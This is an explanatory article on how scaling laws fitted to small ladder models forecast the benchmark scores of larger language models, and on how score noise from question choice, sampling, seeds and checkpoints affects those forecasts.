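# How benchmark noise affects scaling-law forecasts of language model performance

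## What does it mean to forecast a larger model's benchmark score?

A benchmark forecast is an estimate of the score a large language model will reach on a fixed set of test questions, made before the model is trained. The developer first trains and tests much smaller models, called ladder models, which vary in size and training duration. The developer then fits a formula, called a scaling law, to the results and extends it to the size of the large model, called the target model. Usually the developer can afford to train the target model only once.

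Some of these forecasts land within a point of the score the target model later gets, and others miss by ten points or more. Benchmark scores also vary for reasons unrelated to ability, and this variation is called noise. Benchmarks with more noise tend to have worse forecasts, but it is harder to establish whether the noise causes the errors.

### Models, training and loss

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A small model has millions of parameters and a large one has many billions. During training, the model is run on a large body of text, and its parameters are changed slightly after each batch to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

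The size of a training run depends on the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. These determine its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. Under it, training a model with 13 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 3.9 × 10²³ operations.

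Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different steps of training. Near the end of a long run, neighbouring checkpoints have had almost the same training, so there is little reason to expect any real difference in ability between them.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits, and a probability of 1 gives 0 bits. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and the pretraining loss is the average loss per token over a large sample of general text.

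### Benchmarks and how they are marked

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is its result under that rule, usually the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

Multiple-choice benchmarks usually use accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the correct option. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a short passage, and ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions. A model that guesses among four options scores about 25%. Benchmarks that require the model to write out its own answer, such as the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, often use exact match, which gives credit only if the text agrees with a reference answer. Programming benchmarks such as HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, use pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's single attempt passes a set of tests.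 Guessing earns almost nothing under exact match or pass@1. A benchmark's floor is the score of a model too weak for the task, whether that is zero or chance level.

Each of these rules scores an answer as either right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct option of a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.20 and a wrong option 0.35. If further training raises the correct option to 0.30 and the wrong option stays at 0.35, the model has improved but its accuracy hasn't changed. A further small rise, past 0.35, changes the score from wrong to right. The loss on the correct answer falls with each of these increases.

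### Why developers want forecasts

Most forecasts are meant to help a developer choose between two collections of training text, training methods or model designs when trying both at full size would be too expensive. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such comparisons as a main driver of progress in language models. Even the experiments used to make these choices are expensive. Lourie and colleagues cite estimates that experiments now cost more than a model's final training run.

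For such a choice, only the order of the candidates matters. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared models trained on 25 collections of text, which make 300 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the small models ranked in the same order on a benchmark as the models with one billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that keep their order, so 80% means 240 of the 300 pairs. Random guessing would give about 50%. A developer can also fit a separate scaling law for each candidate and compare the forecasts at full size, though every candidate then needs its own ladder.

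Other decisions, such as whether to start a large run at all, depend on the level of the score. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) cites the extreme cost of pretraining as the reason its method aims for predictability before the largest models are run. If two forecasts are both five points too high, a developer comparing two data sets still picks the right one, but a developer who needs a certain score to justify the expense may waste the money.

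Forecasts can also give early warning of a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) argued that having some sense of these capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's pass rate on part of one benchmark, HumanEval, by extrapolating from models with at most 1,000 times less compute. However, the report also says that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse with scale. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) says that reliable forecasts of accuracy would help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. For that purpose, the direction of an error matters as well as its size, because a forecast that is too low leaves the safety team unprepared.

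### Smooth losses and irregular scores

Pretraining loss is much easier to forecast than a benchmark score. Marin, an open project that trains language models, registered a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series before the run ended. That model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the scaling law came within 0.2% of the model's final loss, and the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run.

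Benchmark scores behave less regularly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that some tasks improve steadily as models grow, while others level off and a few get worse. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on how benchmark performance varies with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could change the trend completely. The 39% figure covers only linear scaling laws, so a benchmark that doesn't fit one may still follow some other regular curve.

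Forecasting the loss can't replace forecasting benchmark scores, because two models with similar loss can differ in what they can do. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text and compared this ranking with the models' scores on six hard benchmarks. The rank correlation averaged 0.36, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. Those models came from six families and were trained differently, so this is a harsher test than comparing models on a ladder, which all follow one recipe. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities so long as the pretraining data stay the same. Even if that holds, the developer still has to estimate how much a given fall in loss will add to a given benchmark score, and the ladder models' benchmark scores are the only data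 for that estimate.

### Two ways to state the error

Prediction error is the gap between the forecast and the score that the target model actually gets. Absolute error gives the gap in points:

absolute error = |forecast − measured score|

Relative error divides the gap by the measured score:

relative error = |forecast − measured score| ÷ measured score

Absolute and relative error can give very different impressions of the same forecast. A miss of 2 points is 2.5% of a score of 80 but 40% of a score of 5. Papers often write both kinds of error with a percent sign, which can confuse readers. For example, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports a mean absolute error of 3.56%, measured in points of accuracy, for a standard type of scaling law over 66 tasks.

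Heineman and colleagues used ladder models of 3.2 billion parameters or fewer to forecast the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters, and they report both errors for these forecasts. The table gives some of their results. Dividing one error by the other gives the measured scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Measured score (approx.) | Absolute error (points) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
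| HellaSwag | Continuing a passage | 84 | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 82 | 0.89 | 1.1% |
| Minerva MATH | Competition mathematics | 7 | 1.08 | 15.3% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 51 | 1.68 | 3.3% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 36 | 7.46 | 20.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 65 | 8.44 | 13.0% |
| Minerva MATH 500 | 500 competition problems | 6 | 17.35 | 306% |

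PIQA and Minerva MATH have almost the same error in points, but Minerva MATH's relative error is about fourteen times as large because the model gets so few of its problems right. ARC-Challenge has a larger error than GSM8K in points but a smaller relative error, so the choice of measure can change how benchmarks rank.

At low scores, relative error can also be much larger for forecasts that are too high than for those that are too low. A sensible forecast of a percentage is never below zero, so it can fall short by at most 100% of the measured score, but it can overshoot by far more. The 306% for Minerva MATH 500 corresponds to a forecast of about 23 for a model that scored about 6. One error this large can dominate an average over many benchmarks. Relative error is useful for comparing quantities in different units, such as accuracy and loss, but the error in points is usually more informative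 for a developer deciding whether a score will be high enough.

### Steady and unsteady benchmarks

HellaSwag is at one end of the table and ARC-Challenge is near the other, and HellaSwag's scores are also steadier. Heineman and colleagues tracked models' scores during training and found that the ARC-Challenge accuracy of a model with one billion parameters ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints, although its knowledge of science can hardly have changed between them. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the typical fluctuation from checkpoint to checkpoint was 0.5% of the average score on HellaSwag and 2.1% on ARC-Challenge.

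Noise affects both the scores a developer uses to fit the curve and the score used to judge the forecast. The 13-billion-parameter model's ARC-Challenge score fluctuated by about 1.4% of its average near the end of training, which is far too little to explain the forecast's 13% error. Noise in the ladder models' scores might explain more of it, since a small error in a fitted curve can grow when the curve extends far beyond the data. Or most of the error might have nothing to do with noise. The central question about forecasts of this kind is how much of the error on a noisy benchmark comes from the noise, because that determines whether steadier measurements would improve the forecasts.

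A forecast can be wrong for two reasons other than noise. The ladder models may all score at the floor, in which case their results contain no trend to extend, however carefully the developer measures them. Or the curve may have the wrong shape, which would cause a systematic error that would remain even if every score were free of noise.

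## How is a scaling law fitted to benchmark results?

Most current methods forecast a benchmark score in two steps. The first step forecasts the probability the target model will give to the correct answers, and the second converts that into accuracy, the share of questions the model will get right. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024; revised August 2025) describes a detailed version of this method. Marin also used a two-step forecast for its Delphi models. Other methods forecast an average over many benchmarks, or forecast accuracy directly from compute.

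### The ladder models and their targets

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 ladder models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training durations for each size. The shortest duration used the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, and the longest used ten times as much. "Chinchilla-optimal" refers to Chinchilla, a language model whose developers worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data to minimize loss.

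The forecasts were for two target models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Both had far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Developers often train this way because a smaller model costs less to run. The 13-billion-parameter model was ten times larger than any model on the ladder and took about 195 times as much compute as the largest ladder run. The forecast also had to extend to a higher ratio of data to size, since this target had about 385 tokens per parameter and no ladder model had more than about 200. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the targets.

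All the benchmarks were multiple-choice tasks in a format called ranked classification. The test program gives the model the question followed by each option in turn, and the option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write an answer.

### Step one: from size and data to task loss

The first step is to forecast task loss. This is the negative log-probability, in bits, that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Suppose the correct answer is 10 bytes long and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 512. The negative log-probability is 9 bits, so the task loss is 0.9 bits per byte. Dividing by length stops long answers from dominating the average, and using bytes rather than tokens makes the loss comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

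Bhagia and colleagues assume that task loss follows the formula that the Chinchilla developers used for pretraining loss:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the task loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the part of the loss due to the model's limited size. A sets the term's scale, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the corresponding term for limited training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, so no forecast can go below it.

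The researchers measure L for each ladder model and know its N and D, which leaves five unknown numbers: A, B, α, β and E. A computer finds them by starting from a guess and adjusting it repeatedly to bring the formula closer to the 16 measured losses. The measure of closeness is the Huber loss. For a gap r between formula and measurement, this is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise,

where δ is a small threshold chosen in advance. Ordinary least squares uses r² throughout, so a gap ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. Under the Huber loss, gaps above the threshold count roughly in proportion to their size, and one unusual ladder model has less power to pull the curve towards itself.

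This step uses only the final checkpoint of each run. A checkpoint from halfway through a run isn't equivalent to a finished model trained on half the data, because developers gradually shrink the parameter updates towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. The fit therefore has only sixteen measurements from which to estimate five unknowns.

### Step two: from task loss to accuracy

The second step uses an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid or logistic curve:

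Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Acc is accuracy, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and L is the task loss from step one. If k is negative, accuracy rises as loss falls. At very high loss the curve flattens at b, which should be near chance level, and at very low loss it approaches a + b. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is there. The same curve can be written with a positive k and a negative a, so the signs of published coefficients may differ even when the curves agree.

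Step two has far more data than step one because it can use checkpoints from the middle of a run. This relies on the assumption that models with the same task loss have the same accuracy, regardless of size or training time. Bhagia and colleagues collected about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy from checkpoints and fitted the four unknowns by least squares.

They prepared the pairs in three ways:

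- They replaced each loss and each accuracy with a moving average over five checkpoints of the same run, which evens out some of the fluctuation.
- They discarded the first 10% of each run, where the measurements are especially erratic.
- They added an artificial anchor point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 1. A model with zero task loss is certain of every correct answer, so it would answer every question correctly.

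A target model usually has a lower task loss than any ladder model, so the forecast relies on a part of the curve where the ladder has no data. The anchor point matters because it limits where the curve can go there. The 1,400 pairs constrain the fit less than 1,400 independent pairs would, because they come from only 16 training runs and neighbouring checkpoints of one run are very similar, even more so after averaging.

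The fit also assumes that task loss is enough to predict accuracy. Task loss depends only on the probability of the correct option, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. If the target model assigns more probability to both the correct option and a plausible wrong one, its accuracy will be lower than the curve predicts.

### An invented example

The model sizes and training durations in this example are those of the ladder and the larger target, but the other numbers are invented. Suppose the fit to a four-option benchmark gives E = 0.55 and α = β = 0.35, and the largest ladder model, with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 256 billion tokens, has a size term of 0.20 and a data term of 0.15. Its task loss is then 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.90.

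The target has 13 billion parameters, ten times as many, so its size term is smaller by a factor of 10^0.35, or about 2.24:

0.20 ÷ 2.24 ≈ 0.09

It trains on 5 trillion tokens, about 19.5 times as many, so its data term is smaller by a factor of 19.5^0.35, or about 2.83:

0.15 ÷ 2.83 ≈ 0.05

The forecast task loss is therefore 0.55 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.69. As the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.69, the probability the model assigns to a correct answer 10 bytes long rises from 1 in 512 to about 1 in 120.

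For the second step, suppose a = 0.75, b = 0.25, L₀ = 0.8 and k = −5. For the largest ladder model, this gives

0.75/(1 + e^(5 × (0.90 − 0.8))) + 0.25 ≈ 0.53

and for the target

0.75/(1 + e^(5 × (0.69 − 0.8))) + 0.25 ≈ 0.72.

The forecast is that accuracy will rise from about 53% to about 72%. The table also gives figures for three of the smaller ladder models, calculated in the same way.

| Model (invented results) | Size term | Data term | Task loss | Accuracy |
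|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190M parameters, 3.8B tokens | 0.39 | 0.65 | 1.60 | 26% |
| 190M parameters, 38B tokens | 0.39 | 0.29 | 1.23 | 33% |
| 1.3B parameters, 26B tokens | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 40% |
| 1.3B parameters, 256B tokens | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 53% |
| 13B parameters, 5T tokens (target) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 72% |

The smallest model scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing, although its task loss already fits the trend. Between the first two rows, loss falls by 0.36 and accuracy rises by about 6 points. Between the last two rows, loss falls by only 0.21, but accuracy rises by 19 points. In this steep part of the curve, accuracy changes by almost a point for each 0.01 change in loss, so an error of 0.05 in the loss forecast would move the accuracy forecast by more than four points.

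E also limits what the formula can forecast. Even with infinite model size and data, the loss would be 0.55 and the accuracy about 83%. If the fitted E were too high, accuracy forecasts for very large models would be too low.

### How close the forecasts came

For both targets, Bhagia and colleagues forecast accuracy to within 2 points on four tasks. The mean error over all eight tasks they tested was about 4 points, so their forecasts for the other four were off by roughly 6 points or more on average. Scores tended to vary more between checkpoints on the tasks with larger errors.

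This result is useful given that it took about 1% of the targets' compute. An error of 2 points is small compared with the 19-point gain in the invented example, but it could be too large for choosing between two data sets whose scores differ by 1 point.

### Forecasting an average over many tasks

An average over many benchmarks can be easier to forecast than any one of them. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models on three collections of text and forecast the average error rate (1 minus accuracy) over 17 tasks.

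Their method also has two steps, but the quantity in the middle is the loss on a sample of general web text instead of the loss on the benchmark's answers. They express this loss in terms of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter M:

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

This is the Chinchilla formula with the two exponents set equal. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, the number of parameters is N = √(C/6M) and the number of tokens is D = √(CM/6). Substituting these into A/N^α + B/D^α + E gives the formula above, with η = α/2. The new constants a and b are A and B multiplied by 6^η, and are unrelated to the a and b of the sigmoid. For a fixed M, the part of the loss above E falls as a power of compute.

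The second step converts the loss into the average error rate:

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate that the curve approaches at very high loss, and k and γ set how fast the error falls as the loss decreases. Each equal drop in loss reduces the error by more than the last, until the loss reaches its own lower limit, E. The sigmoid, by contrast, levels off at high accuracy.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the first formula to five small models. To fit the second, they added a sixth model with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the compute used for the experiments about tenfold. They then forecast the average error rate of a target model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. The forecast had a relative error of 0.05%, and the experiments behind it used 20 times less compute than the target. For a second target, with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion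 tokens, the relative error was 3.6%.

The 0.05% error was probably partly luck. When the researchers left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the error for the same target rose to 10.64%. The choice of tasks also helped. A model with only 154 million parameters had already scored at least 10 points above chance on each of the 17 tasks, so the average included none on which every small model was guessing.

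Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. The forecast error rate on HellaSwag had a relative error of 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. Yet HellaSwag is one of the steadiest benchmarks, and Heineman and colleagues forecast it to within a third of a point using task loss and a sigmoid. Fluctuating scores are therefore unlikely to explain the failure. The more likely causes are general loss, the shape of the second curve and the small size of the ladder models.

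An average can also hide forecast errors on individual tasks. If one task comes out five points above its forecast and another five points below, the forecast of their average is exactly right, but it misleads a developer who needs a good score on the second task.

### The Llama 3 variant

Meta used a two-step forecast for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The company first trained models of several sizes at each of several compute budgets. It fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took the model size at its lowest point as the best for that budget. With one best model per budget, the forecast can use compute as its only input, instead of size and data separately.

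The paper describes the two fits in words. The first is a straight line relating compute to the negative log-probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length. The second is a sigmoid relating that quantity to accuracy. In symbols, with compute on a logarithmic scale, they are

L = p − q·log C

Acc = sigmoid(L)

where p and q are constants found from the data. The straight line has no equivalent of E, so if it were extended far enough the loss would fall to zero and below. It can only be an approximation over a limited range.

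Meta's method differs from the ladder recipe mainly in the data for the second step. Meta fitted the straight line only to its new small models, which used at most 10²² operations, but it added the older Llama 2 models to the sigmoid fit. Those models were trained with more compute, so they supplied measurements at lower losses than the small models could reach. But Llama 2 was trained on different text and split text into tokens differently, and the fit assumes that neither difference changes how loss relates to accuracy.

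The target model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of the new small models, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the forecast for ARC-Challenge was only slightly too low. Heineman and colleagues' forecast for the same benchmark was off by more than eight points, even though they extrapolated much less far. Having real measurements at low losses may explain some of the difference. However, ARC-Challenge is the only benchmark for which Meta shows the forecast, and one success could be partly chance.

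### Going straight from compute to accuracy

A direct fit leaves out the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose the formula

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The formula applies to models with the same number of tokens per parameter, which was 20 in their main experiments. It can also be written as Q = e^(−A/C^α). Accuracy is close to 0 when compute is small and approaches 1 as compute grows, with an S-shaped rise in between. A plain power law for accuracy itself wouldn't fit, because scores on benchmarks such as HellaSwag rise faster and faster at first and slow down later.

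Because the formula starts at zero, multiple-choice scores need rescaling first:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

The researchers estimated Q_random, the score at chance level, by averaging the results of ten very small models. In the invented example, the largest ladder model scores 53%, which is 28 points above chance out of a possible 75. Q′ is therefore about 0.38, and −log Q′, using natural logarithms, is about 0.97. If α were 0.2, ten times the compute would divide −log Q′ by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, leaving 0.61. That corresponds to a Q′ of about 0.54 and an accuracy of about 66%.

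For models with different numbers of tokens per parameter, Krajewski and colleagues use a version with separate terms for size and data:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The size-and-data formula has the same form as step one in the ladder recipe, but it omits E on the assumption that a model with unlimited compute could answer every question correctly. Since some benchmarks contain questions with wrong or ambiguous reference answers, the paper also gives a version in which accuracy levels off below 100%. It fits the size-and-data formula using the Huber loss with a threshold δ of 0.001, so the penalty for almost any meaningful gap between predicted and observed values is proportional to the size of the gap.

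A direct fit works for any kind of score. Task loss is a natural measure when a benchmark supplies the correct answer as text, but many programs can pass the same programming test, so it is less clear which program's probability to measure. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval results was also fairly direct, extending a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate. Direct fits also avoid carrying an error in the loss forecast into a second curve. Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors compound this way and make two-step forecasts less accurate, and the direct fit did better in their own tests.

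However, a direct fit gets less data from each training run, because it uses final scores, while the second step of the ladder recipe uses checkpoints from throughout training. A direct fit also loses the measurements from the weakest models. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their compute formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores varied more and disturbed the fit. With task loss, even a model that scores at chance can contribute to the first step of the ladder recipe.

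Other direct methods use different curves. Van Adrichem and colleagues use a sigmoid of the logarithm of compute as their baseline. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to the upper range of model scores at each level of compute, instead of to their average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the past results of many models to predict how accuracy will continue.

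The published errors of these methods are hard to compare, partly because some forecasts extrapolate much further than others. The table compares each target's compute with that of the largest model used to fit the first or only formula. For the averages over 17 tasks, the comparison is with the largest model used in either fit.

| Method | What it forecasts | Quantity in between | Target's compute ÷ largest fitted model's |
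|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fit (Krajewski and colleagues) | Single benchmarks | None | Up to 6.7 |
| Average over tasks (Gadre and colleagues) | Average of 17 tasks | Loss on general text | About 24 and 32 |
| Ladder recipe (Bhagia and colleagues) | Single benchmarks | Task loss | About 84 and 195 |
| Llama 3 | Single benchmarks | Length-adjusted answer loss | About 3,800 |

The direct fit had a mean error of about 2 points over twelve benchmarks, while the ladder recipe had a mean error of about 4 points over eight. However, the direct fit's targets were much closer to the models used in the fit. The benchmarks and training data also differed.

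## What makes a benchmark score noisy, and how is the noise measured?

A scaling law is usually fitted to one score per ladder model. That score would change slightly if the developer trained the model again or tested it on new questions of the same kind. These differences come from five sources.

| Source of noise | What could have been different | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Which questions the test contains | Calculate it from the score and the number of questions |
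| Answer sampling | The words the model happens to pick | Run the same test again |
| Initialisation | The random parameter values at the start of training | Train another model from different values |
| Data order | The order of the training text | Train another model on reshuffled text |
| Stopping step | The moment at which training ends | Test several late checkpoints |

Initialisation and data order are the most expensive to measure, since each new measurement takes a full training run.

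### The choice of questions

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and a test contains n of those questions, picked at random. The typical distance between the test score and p is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 40% on 500 questions, about the size of Minerva MATH 500, has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The same score on 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, has a standard error of 0.4 points. Roughly 95% of such tests would give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy, p.

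Part of this noise cancels when every model answers the same questions. If a test happens to contain unusually hard questions, all the models score lower and the gaps between them change less. For two models A and B, the variance of the difference on a question is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to get the same questions right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) predicts this even for unrelated models, so it recommends comparing models question by question wherever possible.

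Suppose model A answers 200 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 220, a gap of 4 percentage points. If the models were tested on different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.1 points. If they were tested on the same questions, and only B was right on 40 of them and only A on 20, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, because the models' results match on the other 440 questions.

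In a forecast, the ladder models and the target model are scored on the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers all of their scores, so the curve fitted to the ladder scores already includes most of the effect. Some error remains because changing the questions can affect some models' scores and not others'. For example, replacing a few hard questions with easier ones might raise the ladder models' scores by two points but leave the target's score unchanged if the target could answer both versions.

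### Randomly sampled answers

When a model writes out its answer, the test program often picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Ranked classification, the multiple-choice format used in the ladder recipe, has none of this noise because the program only compares the probabilities of the options.

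*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) measured the noise in scores on problems from two mathematics competitions, AMC and AIME, by testing the same checkpoints three times. The standard deviation across the three tests was 0.2 to 0.8 points on the 83 AMC problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on the 30 AIME problems. Each score was an average over 32 attempts per problem. With only one attempt, the noise would be √32 times as large, or roughly 4 to 7 points on AIME.

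Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from the effect of the questions:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Let q be the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. Data variance is the variance of q from one question to another, and prediction variance is the average of q(1 − q). Consider three models that all average 50%:

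- One always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong. The variance per question is 0.25, and all of it is data variance.
- Another has an even chance on every question. The variance is again 0.25, and all of it is prediction variance.
- Another has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. The data variance is 0.16 and the prediction variance is 0.09.

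The total is p(1 − p) in each case, so for a model that gives one answer per question, the standard-error formula already covers both kinds of noise.

Using the same questions for both models reduces the data noise in a comparison but leaves the prediction noise, since the models' random draws are independent. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models this way and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Their relative size also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. On the programming benchmark CRUXEval, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, although the total noise hardly changed.

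### Initialisation and data order

Before training starts, a program fills the model's parameters with random numbers and shuffles the training text. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs with different seeds usually produce models of similar quality that give different answers to many questions.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They compared the models' answers using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. By the end of training, models of the same size with different seeds had a κ of only about 0.5. Their overall accuracy was generally consistent, because questions that one model got wrong and the other got right largely offset each other.

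Madaan, Singh and colleagues had earlier measured seed noise in larger models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initialisation. The table gives the standard deviation across the ten models, averaged over 21 points in training. The last column gives the standard error, which is the paper's 95% interval divided by 1.96.

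| Benchmark | Questions | Mean final score | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Standard error from the questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
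| COPA (choosing causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

In the fourteen test versions that Madaan and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of seed noise ranges from about 0.4 to 1.6 times the standard error, and exceeds it in five. A developer who calculates error bars only from the number of questions can therefore miss a source of noise that is just as large. Madaan and colleagues concluded that seed noise is generally well below the 95% interval, but that comparison makes it look small because it sets one standard deviation against nearly two standard errors.

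Madaan and colleagues kept the data order fixed, but this may have left out little of the noise, because the effects of initialisation and data order may not simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small models and found that the standard deviation of their loss was 0.0076 when only the initialisation changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources were independent, changing both would have given about 0.0105. One explanation is that any small disturbance early in training sends a run down a different path, so a second disturbance adds little. Each figure comes from only five runs and is uncertain by about a third, but the paper notes that earlier research found the same pattern. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that the benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models still varied substantially between seeds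 when the data order was fixed.

### The stopping step: checkpoint noise, signal and their ratio

When a model gives the right option and a wrong one almost equal probability, a single training step can change its answer. The benchmark score therefore moves up and down from step to step, and the final score depends partly on where the run ends. A developer can measure this noise from a single run by comparing the scores of its last few checkpoints.

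Heineman and colleagues define checkpoint noise as the standard deviation of these scores divided by their mean:

noise = √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²/(n − 1)) ÷ m̄

Here m₁ to mₙ are the scores of the last n checkpoints and m̄ is their mean. If five checkpoints score 40, 41, 39, 40.5 and 39.5, the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 0.79 points, so the noise is 0.79/40, or about 2%.

Whether 2% is a lot depends on how far apart the models are that a developer wants to compare. Heineman and colleagues therefore also define signal, using the scores of a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute:

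signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score

If the models' scores run from 36 to 46 with a mean of 40, the signal is the range divided by the mean, 10/40, or 25%. Dividing the signal by the checkpoint noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio, which is about 13 in this example. Because the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, one unusually weak model can raise the signal a great deal.

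Madaan and colleagues define "signal to noise ratio" differently, as the mean score of one kind of model divided by its standard deviation across seeds. HellaSwag's ratio of about 600 by that definition can't be compared with the ratio of about 40 that Heineman and colleagues report for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Can one run stand in for many?

Checkpoint noise can be measured by running extra tests on an existing training run, without training another model. Measuring the noise from initialisation or data order requires training more models. To find out whether checkpoint noise also reflects these other kinds, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with one billion parameters each. Ten differed only in initialisation and ten only in data order. Training them took about 23,000 GPU-hours.

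To measure initialisation noise and data-order noise on each benchmark, the researchers averaged each run's score over its last checkpoints, then took the standard deviation of those averages across the ten runs. They also measured how much the score moved between successive checkpoints over a whole run, after subtracting the overall improvement. They then compared these quantities with checkpoint noise across benchmarks using R², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with the other.

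| Compared with checkpoint noise | R² |
|---|---|
| Initialisation noise | 0.82 |
| Data-order noise | 0.86 |
| Variation over the whole run | 0.95 |

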